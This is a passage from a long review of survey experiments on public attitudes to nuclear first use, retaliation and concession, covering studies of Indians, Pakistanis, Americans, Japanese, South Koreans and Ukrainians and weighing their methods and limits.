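Pakistani respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons if India had already done so in the survey scenario, while Indian respondents' answers hardly depended on what Pakistan had done. About seven in ten Indian respondents wanted a nuclear response to a conventional attack, although India's government has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The researchers conclude that Pakistan's small nuclear weapons may not calm a crisis as intended, because the Indian public might push its leaders to escalate.

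The shares in the table look alarming partly because every option was a military strike. Respondents who would have preferred to negotiate or do nothing had to settle for the conventional attack. The figures therefore show which weapon people would retaliate with, but not how many wanted to retaliate.

The two Pakistani rows are not fully comparable because the estimates include only respondents who correctly remembered whether the rival had used a nuclear weapon. Pakistanis were much more likely to remember correctly when the strike had been nuclear, and Indians were more likely to do so when it had been conventional. The researchers think many Pakistanis assumed that India would use nuclear weapons, and many Indians assumed that Pakistan would not. Because respondents who remembered incorrectly were left out, the remaining groups are no longer random, and part of the shift among Pakistanis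 could come from differences between the people in each group. The main findings were the same when the researchers included everyone, so the overall willingness to use nuclear weapons is better established than the exact size of the shift.

Many people who chose the low-yield weapon over the high-yield one said they wanted to spare civilians. One Pakistani explained that "we need to take revenge from the [Indian] army, not the general public". These respondents seem to have drawn the line between soldiers and civilians rather than between conventional and nuclear weapons, so they respected noncombatant immunity while breaking the nuclear taboo. If many people think this way, smaller and more accurate weapons will weaken public resistance to nuclear use.

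Hostility towards the rival also affected the answers. Respondents said how warmly they felt towards their fellow citizens and towards people in other countries. Few felt far colder towards the Chinese, Russians, British or Americans than towards their fellow citizens, but 53 per cent of Indians felt that much colder towards Pakistanis, and 42 per cent of Pakistanis towards Indians. Those who did were 10 or 11 points more likely than others to choose the high-yield strike. The difference disappeared among people who had also heard a description of burns, radiation and other effects of each weapon.

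These descriptions had much less effect on the public as a whole. They moved about 5 per cent of Indians away from the high-yield strike, and only when Pakistan's attack had been conventional. They had no clear effect in Pakistan, where respondents were interviewed face to face and may have felt they had to look loyal. Vivid information seems to restrain the angriest citizens, but the evidence does not suggest it would turn a majority against a nuclear response.

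### Nuclear use by another country

Like Ridgway, Dulles expected a nuclear strike to turn friendly countries against the United States. He said that using nuclear weapons to answer a new Soviet blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". During the Vietnam War, a report for the US government predicted that almost every country in Asia would condemn a nuclear strike and that Japan might abandon its treaty obligations.

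Schwartz tested this expectation in 2021 by varying the country that launched the strike. He used two familiar scenarios, an attack on an Islamic State laboratory that killed 1,000 civilians and a war with Iran in which a strike on a city would kill 100,000. He told different groups that different governments had carried out the strike or were considering it.

| Story and respondents | Country using the nuclear weapon | Approved (%) |
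|---|---|---|
| Terrorist laboratory, Americans | United States | 53.8 |
| | France | 54.3 |
| | Pakistan | about 44 |
| | Russia | about 40 |
| Iranian city, Americans | United States | 53.7 |
| | Israel | 48.9 |
| Terrorist laboratory, Indians | India | 55.7 |
| | United States | 54.5 |

People approved of a nuclear strike by a friendly country about as readily as one by their own. They approved less of a strike by a rival, and Indians likewise supported a Pakistani strike less than an Indian or American one. Even so, about two in five Americans approved of Russia using a nuclear weapon. Schwartz concludes that the public sees allies as part of its own group and treats their violence as legitimate protection.

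Before running the surveys, he registered a prediction that people would judge an ally's nuclear strike more harshly than their own country's. The failed prediction makes it unlikely that he designed the study to get this result, but it also means that he fitted this part of his theory to the data afterwards. The samples were also small, with about 200 American readers for each laboratory version, so the survey could have missed a difference of up to 10 points between France and the United States. In the Iranian story, the estimated 5-point gap between an American and an Israeli strike may be real, although it was not statistically significant.

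A further experiment tested whether Americans disliked the Russian strike because it was nuclear, by comparing nuclear and conventional attacks on the laboratory by the United States and by Russia. When the United States attacked, 72.8 per cent of Americans approved of a conventional strike and 62.9 per cent of a nuclear one. When Russia attacked, approval was 23.5 points lower for the conventional strike and 16 points lower for the nuclear one. Americans objected mainly to Russia, and Russia would gain little approval by using conventional weapons instead. The 10-point difference between the two American strikes is close to the 11 points that Sagan and Valentino found in the Iran story, which suggests that a modest dislike of nuclear weapons persists across different stories.

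These results cast doubt on the officials' fears but don't disprove them. Schwartz asked people whether they approved of a strike, not whether their country should stay allied with the government that ordered it. The publics that worried American officials were mostly in Western Europe and Japan, but he surveyed only Americans and Indians. The Indian result is the most relevant to the officials' question because it shows how citizens of another country see an American strike, but the target was a terrorist group that most Indians would also want to stop. Allied publics could well react worse to a strike on a city in a war they opposed.

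### Wanting both deterrence and disarmament

In June 2023, while Russian threats over Ukraine kept nuclear weapons in the news, Sukin and colleagues surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries on six continents. They recruited respondents online and matched each national sample to the country's population by age and gender. The survey did not include an experiment, but it covered many countries where researchers had rarely or never asked the public about nuclear weapons.

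Respondents could score up to three points for supporting deterrence, one each for approving of American nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on an ally, approving of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack, and wanting their own country to acquire nuclear weapons or build more. They could also score up to three points for supporting disarmament, one each for strongly disagreeing that nuclear use can be moral, wanting a smaller American arsenal, and backing the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In every country most people scored at least one point on both scales, and the most common result was two out of three on each.

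Large majorities in every country surveyed supported the treaty, including 75 per cent of people in countries under American nuclear protection. Majorities also approved of American nuclear retaliation in every country where the team asked about it. Across the whole sample, 53 per cent approved of American nuclear first use in response to a conventional attack.

The same person can hold opposing views about nuclear weapons. In Turkey, 66 per cent of respondents wanted their country to build them and 53 per cent strongly disagreed that using them can be moral, so at least 19 per cent held both opinions. Sukin and colleagues compare such people to voters who want lower taxes and better public services, but want other people to pay. Similarly, someone might want nuclear weapons for their own country and disarmament for everyone else. Another person might see a ban as the best outcome and deterrence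 as the best protection until then.

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the wording of the questions. The survey described the treaty as one that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide", without mentioning that joining it could mean giving up American nuclear protection. A respondent can support a worldwide ban and approve of retaliation without contradiction, because if every country obeyed the ban, there would be no nuclear attack to retaliate against. The answers show that people do not reject nuclear weapons in all circumstances, but not how they would choose if the two policies conflicted.

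The survey covered five countries with nuclear weapons, and the views of their citizens varied widely.

| Country | Strongly disagree that nuclear use can be moral (%) | Want more nuclear weapons for their country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 36 |
| United States | 38 | 34 |
| France | 36 | 39 |
| China | 28 | not asked |
| India | 25 | 75 |

The British were again the most reluctant, and the French and Americans were again alike. Sukin and colleagues found this with different questions and a different sample, which supports the ranking in *Kettles of Hawks*. India stood out, as it did in the Kashmir experiment. Americans were in the middle, but all five publics were less opposed on moral grounds than people in Slovakia (70 per cent), Italy (62 per cent) and Germany (61 per cent). Living in a nuclear-armed state may make people more accepting of nuclear use, though Indonesians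 and Nigerians, whose countries have no nuclear weapons and have joined the treaty, gave answers close to India's.

### American and international patterns

In Britain, France, Israel and India, as in the United States, researchers have found a willingness to support a nuclear strike that brings a clear advantage, and the most hostile or vengeful citizens tend to favour using nuclear weapons. People in China are also ready to approve of a decision they would not have made themselves, despite the country's very different political system.

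Resistance to nuclear weapons themselves is harder to generalise. Americans prefer conventional weapons when either kind would work, and Russians disapproved more of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a hypothetical war with NATO. Indians and Pakistanis preferred a small nuclear weapon even when the conventional one would kill just as many people. This may be partly because the scenario included an attack on their own territory, but Indians preferred a nuclear response even after a purely conventional attack, which suggests that the American reluctance is not universal.

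Fear of retaliation also seems to restrain some publics more than others. Schwartz notes that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with Russia or North Korea, both of which could strike back. Neighboring Pakistan could also strike back at India, but most Indians still chose a nuclear response. Some Indians who chose the conventional strike mentioned the danger of nuclear war, so the fear was present in India but affected fewer people.

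Research on trading foreign civilians' lives for soldiers' lives relies most heavily on American evidence. The studies that varied how many soldiers a nuclear strike would save all asked Americans about killing Iranians. The British and French might make a similar trade, since they also put their compatriots first, but how much they support bombing a terrorist base does not show how many civilians they would kill to save an army.

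## Experiments on retaliation after a nuclear attack

In the first-use experiments, respondents had to decide whether their own country should break the rule against using nuclear weapons. People may judge a nuclear strike differently once an enemy has broken that rule. In February 2024, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults what their country should do if another country used a nuclear weapon against an American city. Nuclear retaliation was seen as the best option by 38 per cent, while 27 per cent wanted to declare war without using nuclear weapons.

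YouGov also asked about a small nuclear weapon used against an American military target, and about Russian attacks on Ukraine and Chinese attacks on Taiwan. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two warlike answers.

| Nuclear attack | Nuclear retaliation (%) | War without nuclear weapons (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American city | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| American military target, small weapon | 27 | 30 | 57 |
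| Taiwanese city, by China | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Taiwanese military target, small weapon, by China | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Ukrainian city, by Russia | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| Ukrainian military target, small weapon, by Russia | 11 | 21 | 32 |

### Who the attacker hits

Americans were more than twice as likely to want nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on their own country as for one on Ukraine or Taiwan. Most wanted their government to respond to an attack on either place, but in both cases the most popular response was action short of declaring war.

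The kind of target mattered less, and it had a clear effect only when the target was American. Support for nuclear retaliation was 11 points higher if the attack hit an American city than if it hit an American military target. For Ukraine and Taiwan, the gap was 2 or 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Some respondents may have been reacting to the size of the explosion rather than the kind of target, because YouGov described only the weapon used against the military target as small.

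### One answer or a list of answers

A month later, in March 2024, YouGov asked about nuclear retaliation in a different way and got a much higher figure. It asked 2,217 American adults whether they would support or oppose a nuclear response if another country hit the United States with nuclear weapons first. Support was 62 per cent, with 19 per cent opposed.

The 24-point gap probably comes from the questions, since American opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a few weeks. In February respondents picked the best option from a list, and in March they judged a nuclear response by itself. Someone who would rather fight a conventional war can still support a nuclear response if it is the only one offered. If everyone who picked nuclear retaliation from the list would also have supported it in March, nearly two in five of the March supporters would have preferred something else. Approval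 also exceeds preference in the first-use experiments, although the March question did not say that the president had already decided.

In the March survey, far fewer respondents supported an American nuclear first strike (17 per cent) than supported nuclear retaliation. The party gap on retaliation was small by American standards, with 21 per cent of Joe Biden's supporters and 12 per cent of Donald Trump's opposed to a nuclear response. Forty-nine per cent of the sample said that no country should have nuclear weapons, so at least 11 per cent of respondents held that view and also supported nuclear retaliation.

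The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies* also measures support, and its figures are even higher. In its survey, 72 per cent of Americans would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on the United States, and 54 per cent to a chemical or biological attack. For attacks on a NATO ally, the figures were 44 and 31 per cent. Support was therefore 28 points lower for a nuclear attack on an ally than for one on the United States, and 23 points lower for a chemical or biological attack. The type of weapon made a smaller difference, with support 18 points lower for a chemical or biological attack than for a nuclear one when the target was the United States, and 13 points lower when it was an ally.

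A narrow majority of Americans, 54 per cent, endorsed a nuclear reply to a chemical attack. Such a reply would be first use, so they endorsed breaking the nuclear taboo even though the enemy had violated only the taboo on chemical weapons.

### The weapon or the damage

A nuclear attack differs from other attacks in at least two ways. The weapon has a special reputation, and it usually does far more harm. Polls cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tried to do so with a survey experiment on almost 1,100 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They described it in an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers, when Washington expected the first Trump administration to threaten nuclear retaliation for major cyberattacks.

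*Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes an experiment by Kreps and Schneider in which respondents read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant. The attack caused economic damage, killed people or spread nuclear fallout. Each combination of attack and damage was used, giving nine versions of the story. Some were odd, such as a nuclear attack whose effects were economic, but Kreps and Schneider needed them to compare different weapons that did the same harm.

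When an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported air strikes in return if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear, although the number of dead was the same in each case. Most of the difference was between the cyberattack and the two physical attacks. If the nine groups were about equal in size, each had some 120 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 12 points. The 20-point gap between the cyber and nuclear attacks is well above that, but the 7-point gap between the conventional and nuclear attacks is below it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people want to retaliate more forcefully because a weapon is nuclear.

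Kreps and Schneider's experiment might have shown a larger effect with another measure. Its percentages measure support for air strikes, which a respondent could favor after almost any deadly attack. Someone who thought a nuclear attack called for a nuclear reply could only say yes to air strikes, the same answer as someone who thought air strikes were enough.

Kreps and Schneider offer several reasons for the milder reaction to cyberattacks. Investigators can trace an air raid or a missile more easily than a computer intrusion. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, and there would be no bomb to frighten people. No cyberattack had yet killed anyone directly, so respondents may have struggled to imagine one that killed thousands. Respondents' written explanations confirmed that cyberattacks affected them differently, but the experiment did not vary these features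 separately, so it cannot show which mattered.

Support for retaliation also depends on the damage an attack does. In a factorial experiment on cyberattacks against the United States, Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans preferred to respond with a cyberattack but became willing to escalate as the economic damage and the number of deaths rose. Together with Kreps and Schneider's results, this suggests that deaths push people towards a military response and that how the deaths happen determines how far. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* found that the number of American soldiers a strike would save had a large effect on support for using nuclear weapons. No comparable study has varied the number of Americans killed by an enemy's nuclear strike, from none to a whole city, and then given respondents the option of nuclear retaliation. YouGov's two questions about attacks on the United States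 are the nearest substitute.

### A North Korean strike on an ally

The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Scholars call this extended deterrence or the nuclear umbrella. Americans would have to accept the risk of fighting a nuclear war to defend an ally, while the Japanese and South Koreans live near the target of any retaliation. According to Harvard University's *What if North Korea Attacked?*, a notice for a talk by the political scientist Stephen Herzog, disagreement among the three publics about retaliation could make it harder for their governments to act together in a crisis.

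Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022), in *Under the Umbrella*, surveyed nationally representative samples in three countries, 6,623 people in all. Respondents read emergency alerts, written to look realistic, about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. The researchers chose this case because they thought people would be most likely to want nuclear retaliation in it. Even so, support was low in all three countries. It was higher when North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, but still limited, and the three publics differed.

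In a crisis simulation that the same three researchers ran in 2018, 85 per cent of Japanese respondents would not support American nuclear use against North Korea even after a North Korean nuclear strike on Japan. Some of them may have been undecided, but at most 15 per cent of respondents were in favour. The Japanese thus seem to have been less willing to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on their own country than Americans were after an attack on an American city, though comparisons between different surveys are uncertain. Japan's memory of 1945 is an obvious explanation. Another may be fear, because Japan would be within range of any weapons North Korea had left.

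These results are in tension with the 24-country survey of 2023, in which majorities approved of American nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on an ally wherever researchers asked about it. The survey presented retaliation as a policy, while an alert about incoming missiles describes an emergency in which a particular enemy may fire again. The first-use experiments showed the opposite pattern, since Americans who endorse limits on nuclear use in general often drop them in a specific crisis. So a concrete story does not always make people more willing to use nuclear weapons, and its effect seems to depend on what it leads them to think about. The Iran story makes them think about soldiers whom a strike would save, while the Korean one may make them think about further missile attacks.

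Pakistanis reacted to nuclear use far more strongly than the publics in the Korean study. In the Kashmir experiment, the share of Pakistanis who chose a nuclear response of either size rose from about 50 to 76 per cent when India's attack was nuclear. Pakistanis were choosing how to use their own weapons against a neighbour they had fought several times, while Japanese respondents were judging what an ally should do on their behalf.

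#### Soldiers as a tripwire

The United States stations troops in allied countries partly as a tripwire. They may be too few to stop an invasion, but an enemy would have to kill some of them, which would draw the United States into the war. In some versions of the Korean experiment, the attack killed American troops. Allison and colleagues were surprised to find that these deaths did not increase Americans' demands for nuclear retaliation.

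This result seems to contradict the Iran experiments, where American deaths moved opinion more than anything else in the story. But in the Iran story, a nuclear strike on Mashhad would spare thousands of Americans, whereas the soldiers in the Korean story were already dead. If that explains the difference, Americans are more willing to use nuclear weapons to save their soldiers than to avenge them. Testing this would require one experiment that includes both preventable deaths and past ones. The Korean result also covers only nuclear retaliation. The deaths might still have made Americans more willing to fight a conventional war, which is all that a tripwire has to achieve.

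#### Signals of restraint

Support for nuclear retaliation may also depend on what the attacker says and does afterwards. Smetana and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Lauren Sukin, which gave American and South Korean respondents scenarios involving Russia and North Korea. Support for nuclear strikes fell when the adversary signalled nuclear restraint. A respondent who believes the enemy will hold back has less to gain from a nuclear strike and more to lose, because the strike could provoke an attack the enemy had not planned.

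The finding matters for a limited strike, in which an attacker uses one nuclear weapon and holds back the rest. Some strategists expect this to frighten the target into stopping, and others expect it to enrage the target. Sukin's result suggests a third possibility, that visible restraint reduces demand for nuclear retaliation without making people more willing to concede. Her experiment does not settle this, because an enemy that signals restraint before using nuclear weapons is easier to believe than one that has just used them.

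### Threats that might commit a president

Scott Sagan argued in 2000 that threatening nuclear retaliation in advance creates a "commitment trap". He worried that if the enemy attacked anyway, the president would feel bound to use nuclear weapons to avoid looking like a bluffer at home and abroad. American governments have long been vague about how they would respond to chemical and biological attacks, hoping that enemies will fear nuclear retaliation. In 1991 the secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq that if it used such weapons the "American people will demand vengeance", and added that the United States had the means to exact it.

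An experiment published in 2023 tested the part of that argument about citizens on 1,001 Americans recruited through Prolific. Respondents read social media posts by a fictional President Smith, who had learned that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. In one version he only announced the intelligence. In another he added that the American response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" and that all military options were on the table. In the third he threatened to strike back with nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons two days later, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear military response, and respondents said whether they approved of his handling of the crisis and whether they would prefer to use nuclear weapons.

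The design measures audience costs, the domestic support a leader loses by making a threat and not carrying it out. The researchers compared approval of the non-nuclear response between people who had read no threat and people who had read one. Lower approval in the second group indicates an audience cost.

After the explicit nuclear threat, approval fell significantly when the president used conventional weapons instead, so people do notice when a president fails to do exactly what he said. There was no detectable drop in approval when he did this after the vague threat. Among respondents who had read the vague threat, a president who used nuclear weapons was less popular than one who did not, so that threat gave him no public-approval reason to use them. Neither threat increased respondents' own support for nuclear use.

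Respondents might have missed the nuclear hint in the vague threat, so the researchers asked another 151 people how likely various responses seemed after each threat. These people rated nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat, which suggests that they understood the hint, but the sample was too small to rule out a fair-sized difference. The main experiment had about 170 people in each of its six groups, so it could also have failed to detect a small penalty for the vague threat.

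The political scientist Susan Martin, who disputed Sagan's argument when he first made it, thought that a state harms its reputation by failing to punish an attack, but not by punishing it with a different weapon. The experiment supports her view on vague threats. It did not test what happens when a president makes a threat and then does nothing, because the researchers judged that no president would do that after 650 American deaths.

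The results fit the Chicago Council's figures better than one might expect. Only 31 per cent of Americans in that poll supported a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack on a NATO ally, and the experiment's attack on Okinawa was also on an ally, although it killed Americans. About twice as many people would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on an American city, so a president who had made a vague threat before such an attack might be in a different position. Sagan may also be right about leaders even if he is wrong about citizens, because a president who believes that voters will punish him for backing down is caught in the commitment trap whatever they actually think.

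### Revenge as a motive

Baker assumed that Americans would want vengeance. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* that nuclear deterrence has always relied on this assumption. Their article makes a theoretical argument based on research in psychology and evolution, and includes no original survey.

McDermott and her colleagues address the old puzzle of why hardly anyone doubts that a government would retaliate after a devastating nuclear attack, even though its country would gain nothing by firing back. A second strike cannot undo the damage, so a rational government would have no reason to retaliate, and an enemy that understood this would have no reason to fear retaliation. The researchers argue that people want revenge for its own sake, because the prospect of hitting back activates the brain's reward centres and makes people ignore the costs. They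 think natural selection produced this desire because individuals and groups known to take revenge were less likely to be attacked. Anger can therefore deter attacks even when the angry person is not thinking about deterrence.

On this view, the most credible threat comes from someone who will retaliate without weighing the consequences. Most people understand revenge from their own lives, so they expect it from others, and that expectation deters potential attackers.

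#### Anger and hatred

McDermott and colleagues distinguish revenge from negative reciprocity, a measured punishment that matches the original harm. Someone who retaliates in this way is angry and wants the offender to understand the wrong and behave better. Once the offender does, the anger can subside and the two can cooperate again. People who want revenge act out of hatred and want to make the enemy suffer or to destroy it, so their retaliation tends to exceed the original harm, and an apology does not satisfy them. The distinction resembles the one between a limited response and full retaliation.

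In an experiment on the Arab–Israeli conflict, inducing anger made participants more willing to compromise in negotiations, while inducing hatred made them less willing. A survey respondent who reports being furious at the attacker may therefore still favour a settlement.

Hatred is more likely than anger after a devastating surprise attack on a country's own territory, when the enemy seems united and incapable of change. People then hold the whole population responsible for what a few of its members did. Anger is more likely in a limited war, or when the enemy seems divided and some of its people could become allies. In the article's example, Americans who see Iran as an implacable enemy tend to reject any agreement with it, while those who see a possible partner tend to think that better relations would change its behaviour.

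Leaders cannot always steer these feelings. After the American warship Maine sank in 1898, the public demanded war with Spain, despite President McKinley's efforts to hold back that demand and the lack of direct evidence that Spain was responsible. Kreps and Schneider suspected that people hesitate to retaliate for a cyberattack because they cannot be sure who launched it. The reaction to the Maine suggests that this caution can disappear when the public already has a suspect it hates.

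#### How well the theory fits the surveys

The desire for revenge probably explains some of the support for nuclear retaliation. It would help explain why that support is linked to punitiveness, and why many Americans preferred a nuclear attack on Iran to a peace deal. It also fits YouGov's finding that respondents were more willing to use nuclear weapons after an attack on a city than after one on a military target.

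But many respondents did not want nuclear revenge. More than 60 per cent of YouGov's February sample did not choose nuclear retaliation even in response to the loss of an American city, and about a third chose neither kind of war. The tripwire finding is an even bigger problem for the theory. McDermott and colleagues say that states station a few advisers in allied territory because the advisers' deaths would provide the emotional commitment to a war of revenge, but in the Korean experiment such deaths did not make Americans more eager for nuclear retaliation.

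Defenders of the theory could reply that reading an alert on a screen does not produce hatred. This is a serious objection to the surveys, because people who had watched an American city burn might want revenge that they cannot now imagine wanting, and a poll taken in calm conditions would understate that demand. But the reply also makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders could attribute any demand for a huge response to hatred and any preference for a measured one to anger alone. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure the emotions separately and see whether they predict the response.

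Respondents may also support retaliation for reasons other than revenge. They may hope to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, or think that an unanswered nuclear attack would encourage others. An experiment could separate these motives by telling one group that the enemy had fired its last weapon. Retaliation could then no longer prevent a second attack by that enemy, so any remaining support would come from a desire for revenge or a wish to warn other countries.

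### An experiment on conceding or striking back

Almost all these studies test how people want to retaliate, without giving them the option to concede. Lauren Sukin and Sam Seitz have designed an experiment that includes this option, which they presented in Oxford on 10 March 2026 as *How to End a Nuclear War*. The University of Oxford notice for the talk describes the design but gives no results.

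In Sukin and Seitz's experiment, American adults read about an attack on the United States. The target is a conventional military installation, a nuclear facility or a civilian facility, and the attacker uses either conventional or nuclear weapons. Respondents choose whether to concede or retaliate. Those who would retaliate also choose how hard and in what form, with nuclear weapons among the options. Respondents also give their reasons for and against nuclear use. Like Smetana's team, Sukin and Seitz preregistered their design.

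The experiment varies the target and the weapon separately, so it could distinguish their effects, which YouGov's questions combined. If nuclear attacks on military bases produce more demand for retaliation than conventional attacks on the same bases, that would mean the weapon itself provokes people. If instead the weapon makes little difference and attacks on civilian sites produce the strongest reactions, noncombatant immunity may matter more to victims than the nuclear taboo. A nuclear attack could also make some people more ready to concede and others more ready to use nuclear weapons. An average could hide this split, but separate measures of concession and retaliation would reveal it.

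Sukin and Seitz also measure respondents' emotions, both with fixed questions and in their own words, which bears directly on the revenge theory's prediction that hatred and anger lead to different choices. These measures will not prove that the emotion came first, since people who have decided to retaliate may describe themselves as angrier than they were. The notice also does not mention any demand by the attacker, and willingness to concede may depend a great deal on whether the attacker demands a change of policy or territory.

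### How large a response people want

Damon Coletta, whom Smetana and colleagues quote, expects the American public to "clamor for a decisive, wildly disproportionate response" in a nuclear crisis. Existing surveys do not support this prediction, although most of them measure the size of the response badly. YouGov's "nuclear retaliation" could mean one warhead or several hundred, so at most 38 per cent of Americans would choose full retaliation as the best response to an attack on a city, and at most 27 per cent would if a small nuclear weapon were used against a military target. The true shares are probably lower, because some respondents must have had a limited strike in mind.

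The Kashmir experiment is the best evidence on how large a nuclear response people prefer, because its options included a larger and a smaller nuclear weapon. After a nuclear attack, a large majority of Indians and Pakistanis chose one of the two. The smaller weapon was the most popular response, and only about three in ten chose the larger one, even though the setting was hostile and there was no peaceful option.

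Americans do not show the same preference for a limited nuclear response. Many would fight a conventional war after a nuclear attack on their own country. When the attack used a small weapon against a military target, 3 points more of them chose conventional war than nuclear retaliation, a difference too small to show which was ahead. In Kreps and Schneider's experiment, 62 per cent wanted air strikes after a nuclear attack that killed thousands. For attacks on Ukraine or Taiwan, no more than 37 per cent of Americans in YouGov's survey chose war of either kind.

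A president who preferred a conventional response would therefore have a good chance of public support. So would one who preferred a limited nuclear response, because 62 to 72 per cent say they would support nuclear retaliation for an attack on the United States. Opinion leaves the choice fairly open, but it is not clear how long that would last after a real attack. The closest measure of wartime feeling is the 1945 *Fortune* survey, in which nearly a quarter of Americans wished their country had dropped many more atomic bombs. They were also a minority, but the survey came after atomic bombs had destroyed two Japanese cities and Japan had lost the war.

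## Giving way or fighting on after a warning strike

In most retaliation experiments, respondents read about an attack that kills people and say how hard to hit back. A demonstrative strike is meant to win concessions and may kill nobody. In May 2024 the Russian foreign-policy expert Dmitry Suslov wrote that it was time to consider such an explosion. Smetana and Onderco (2024), in *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, quote his argument that it would convince Russia's opponents of "Moscow's resolve to escalate". Whether he is right depends partly on how the people it is meant to frighten would respond. Researchers have asked Ukrainians what they would do after such a strike, and Russians whether they would accept one by their own government.

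### How a demonstration could win concessions

Valeriia Hesse, a researcher at the Odesa Center for Nonproliferation, describes coercion as latent violence that changes what the target expects to lose. *Winning the Game of Chicken With Memes* (Hesse, 2023) separates deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which aims to make one act. A demonstrative strike that comes with demands is an attempt at compellence.

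A simple inequality shows how a warning strike could lead people to give way. Suppose they put a value V on whatever the attacker demands, think the probability of a nuclear attack is p if they refuse, and expect that attack to do harm C. If giving way would end the danger, they should refuse only when V is greater than p × C. Let V be 10 and C be 100. While people think the chance of an attack is 5 per cent, the expected harm is 5, and they refuse. A warning explosion over the sea hurts nobody, but if it convinces them that the chance is now 20 per cent, the expected harm is 20 and they should give way.

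Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, argue that an attack also makes backing down more harmful. A country that yields once may look easy to threaten again, and its citizens may feel humiliated. If H stands for that harm, people refuse when V + H is greater than p × C. If the explosion adds 20 to H, the left side is 30 and the right side 20, so people refuse by a wider margin than before it, which would be a case of provocation.

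The calculation also depends on the attacker keeping its side of the bargain. People who expect it to make new demands have less reason to give way, because doing so would not remove the danger.

### What Ukrainians said they would do

In September 2022, as Russia prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, Vladimir Putin promised to defend Russia's territorial integrity with every weapon available and said he was not bluffing. Two months later, the consultancy Kekst CNC asked 1,000 Ukrainians whether their country should fight on or surrender in four situations. The Munich Security Conference had commissioned the survey for its annual report. The table gives the figures from Odessa Journal's *Munich Security Index 2023*.

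| Russian attack | Continue fighting (%) | Surrender (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing of cities | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| Tactical nuclear weapon over the Black Sea | 91 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear weapon on the battlefield | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapon on a city | 89 | 6 | 6 |

Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so the first row is the baseline. The prospect of an explosion over the Black Sea lowered support for fighting on by 4 points and raised support for surrender by only about one. The prospect of a nuclear attack on a city had hardly any further effect, although it would kill thousands of people and an explosion at sea might kill none. The Munich Security Conference's *Spotlight Ukraine* (2023) concludes that Russian threats had not intimidated Ukrainians.

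Kekst CNC offered only two choices, fighting on or surrender, which is the most extreme form of accommodation. Someone willing to give up Crimea to prevent a second explosion could not say so and might well have chosen to fight on. Probably few people held that view at the time, because 93 per cent of respondents said they would accept a ceasefire only if Russia left all Ukrainian territory, including Crimea.

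In *At Any Cost*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2023) tested smaller concessions a few months before *Kettles of Hawks*, which Dill also co-wrote. They used a conjoint experiment, a kind of factorial experiment in which respondents repeatedly choose between two packages. In July 2022, they asked 1,160 Ukrainians to compare strategies that President Zelensky's government might follow over the next three months. Each strategy came with a territorial outcome, a political outcome, a number of civilian and military deaths, and a risk of a Russian nuclear strike of zero, 5 or 15 per cent.

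An explosion at sea would influence people by convincing them that another strike was likely. The researchers varied that likelihood, so this is a better test of a demonstrative strike than it may seem.

Respondents cared far more about how the war would end than about the harm and risk it involved. They rejected strategies that ended in a Russian-controlled government or the loss of territory, no matter how many deaths or how much nuclear risk the alternative involved. Dill and her colleagues call this categorical resistance, as opposed to weighing harms against benefits.

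#### Two and a half years later

In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people across unoccupied Ukraine between December 2024 and January 2025. Half received the original version, and the other half considered much worse outcomes a year ahead, with 40,000 to 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of 5, 10 or 45 per cent.

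| Measure | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on the chance of choosing a strategy (points) | −36 | about −31 |
| Effect of ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk (points) | −20 | about −12 |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could (%) | 79 | 76–77 |
| Then chose full territorial integrity (%) | 72 | 65 |

Respondents chose between two strategies, so both percentages would be about 50 if the outcome did not matter to them. Ukrainians were almost as opposed to Russian control as before, but more of them would accept losing territory. They were also more willing to accept neutrality, which would mean not joining NATO or the European Union.

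Nuclear risk had a small but growing influence. The effect of the highest level of risk grew by 2 to 5 points after 2022. Raising that level from 15 to 45 per cent added only about 4 points. When respondents could choose between better and worse political or territorial outcomes, every cost in the experiment, including nuclear risk, changed their choices by less than 6 points. They paid much more attention to costs when both strategies led to the same outcome. Most respondents would therefore prefer a lower risk of a nuclear strike if it required no political or territorial concessions, but would not give up their country's independence for it.

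The people most affected by the war were more willing than others to concede territory, especially in the east and in the regions that Russia invaded first. Suffering had apparently not made them less willing to compromise, but people in those regions may differ from other Ukrainians in ways unrelated to the war.

#### Why so few would surrender

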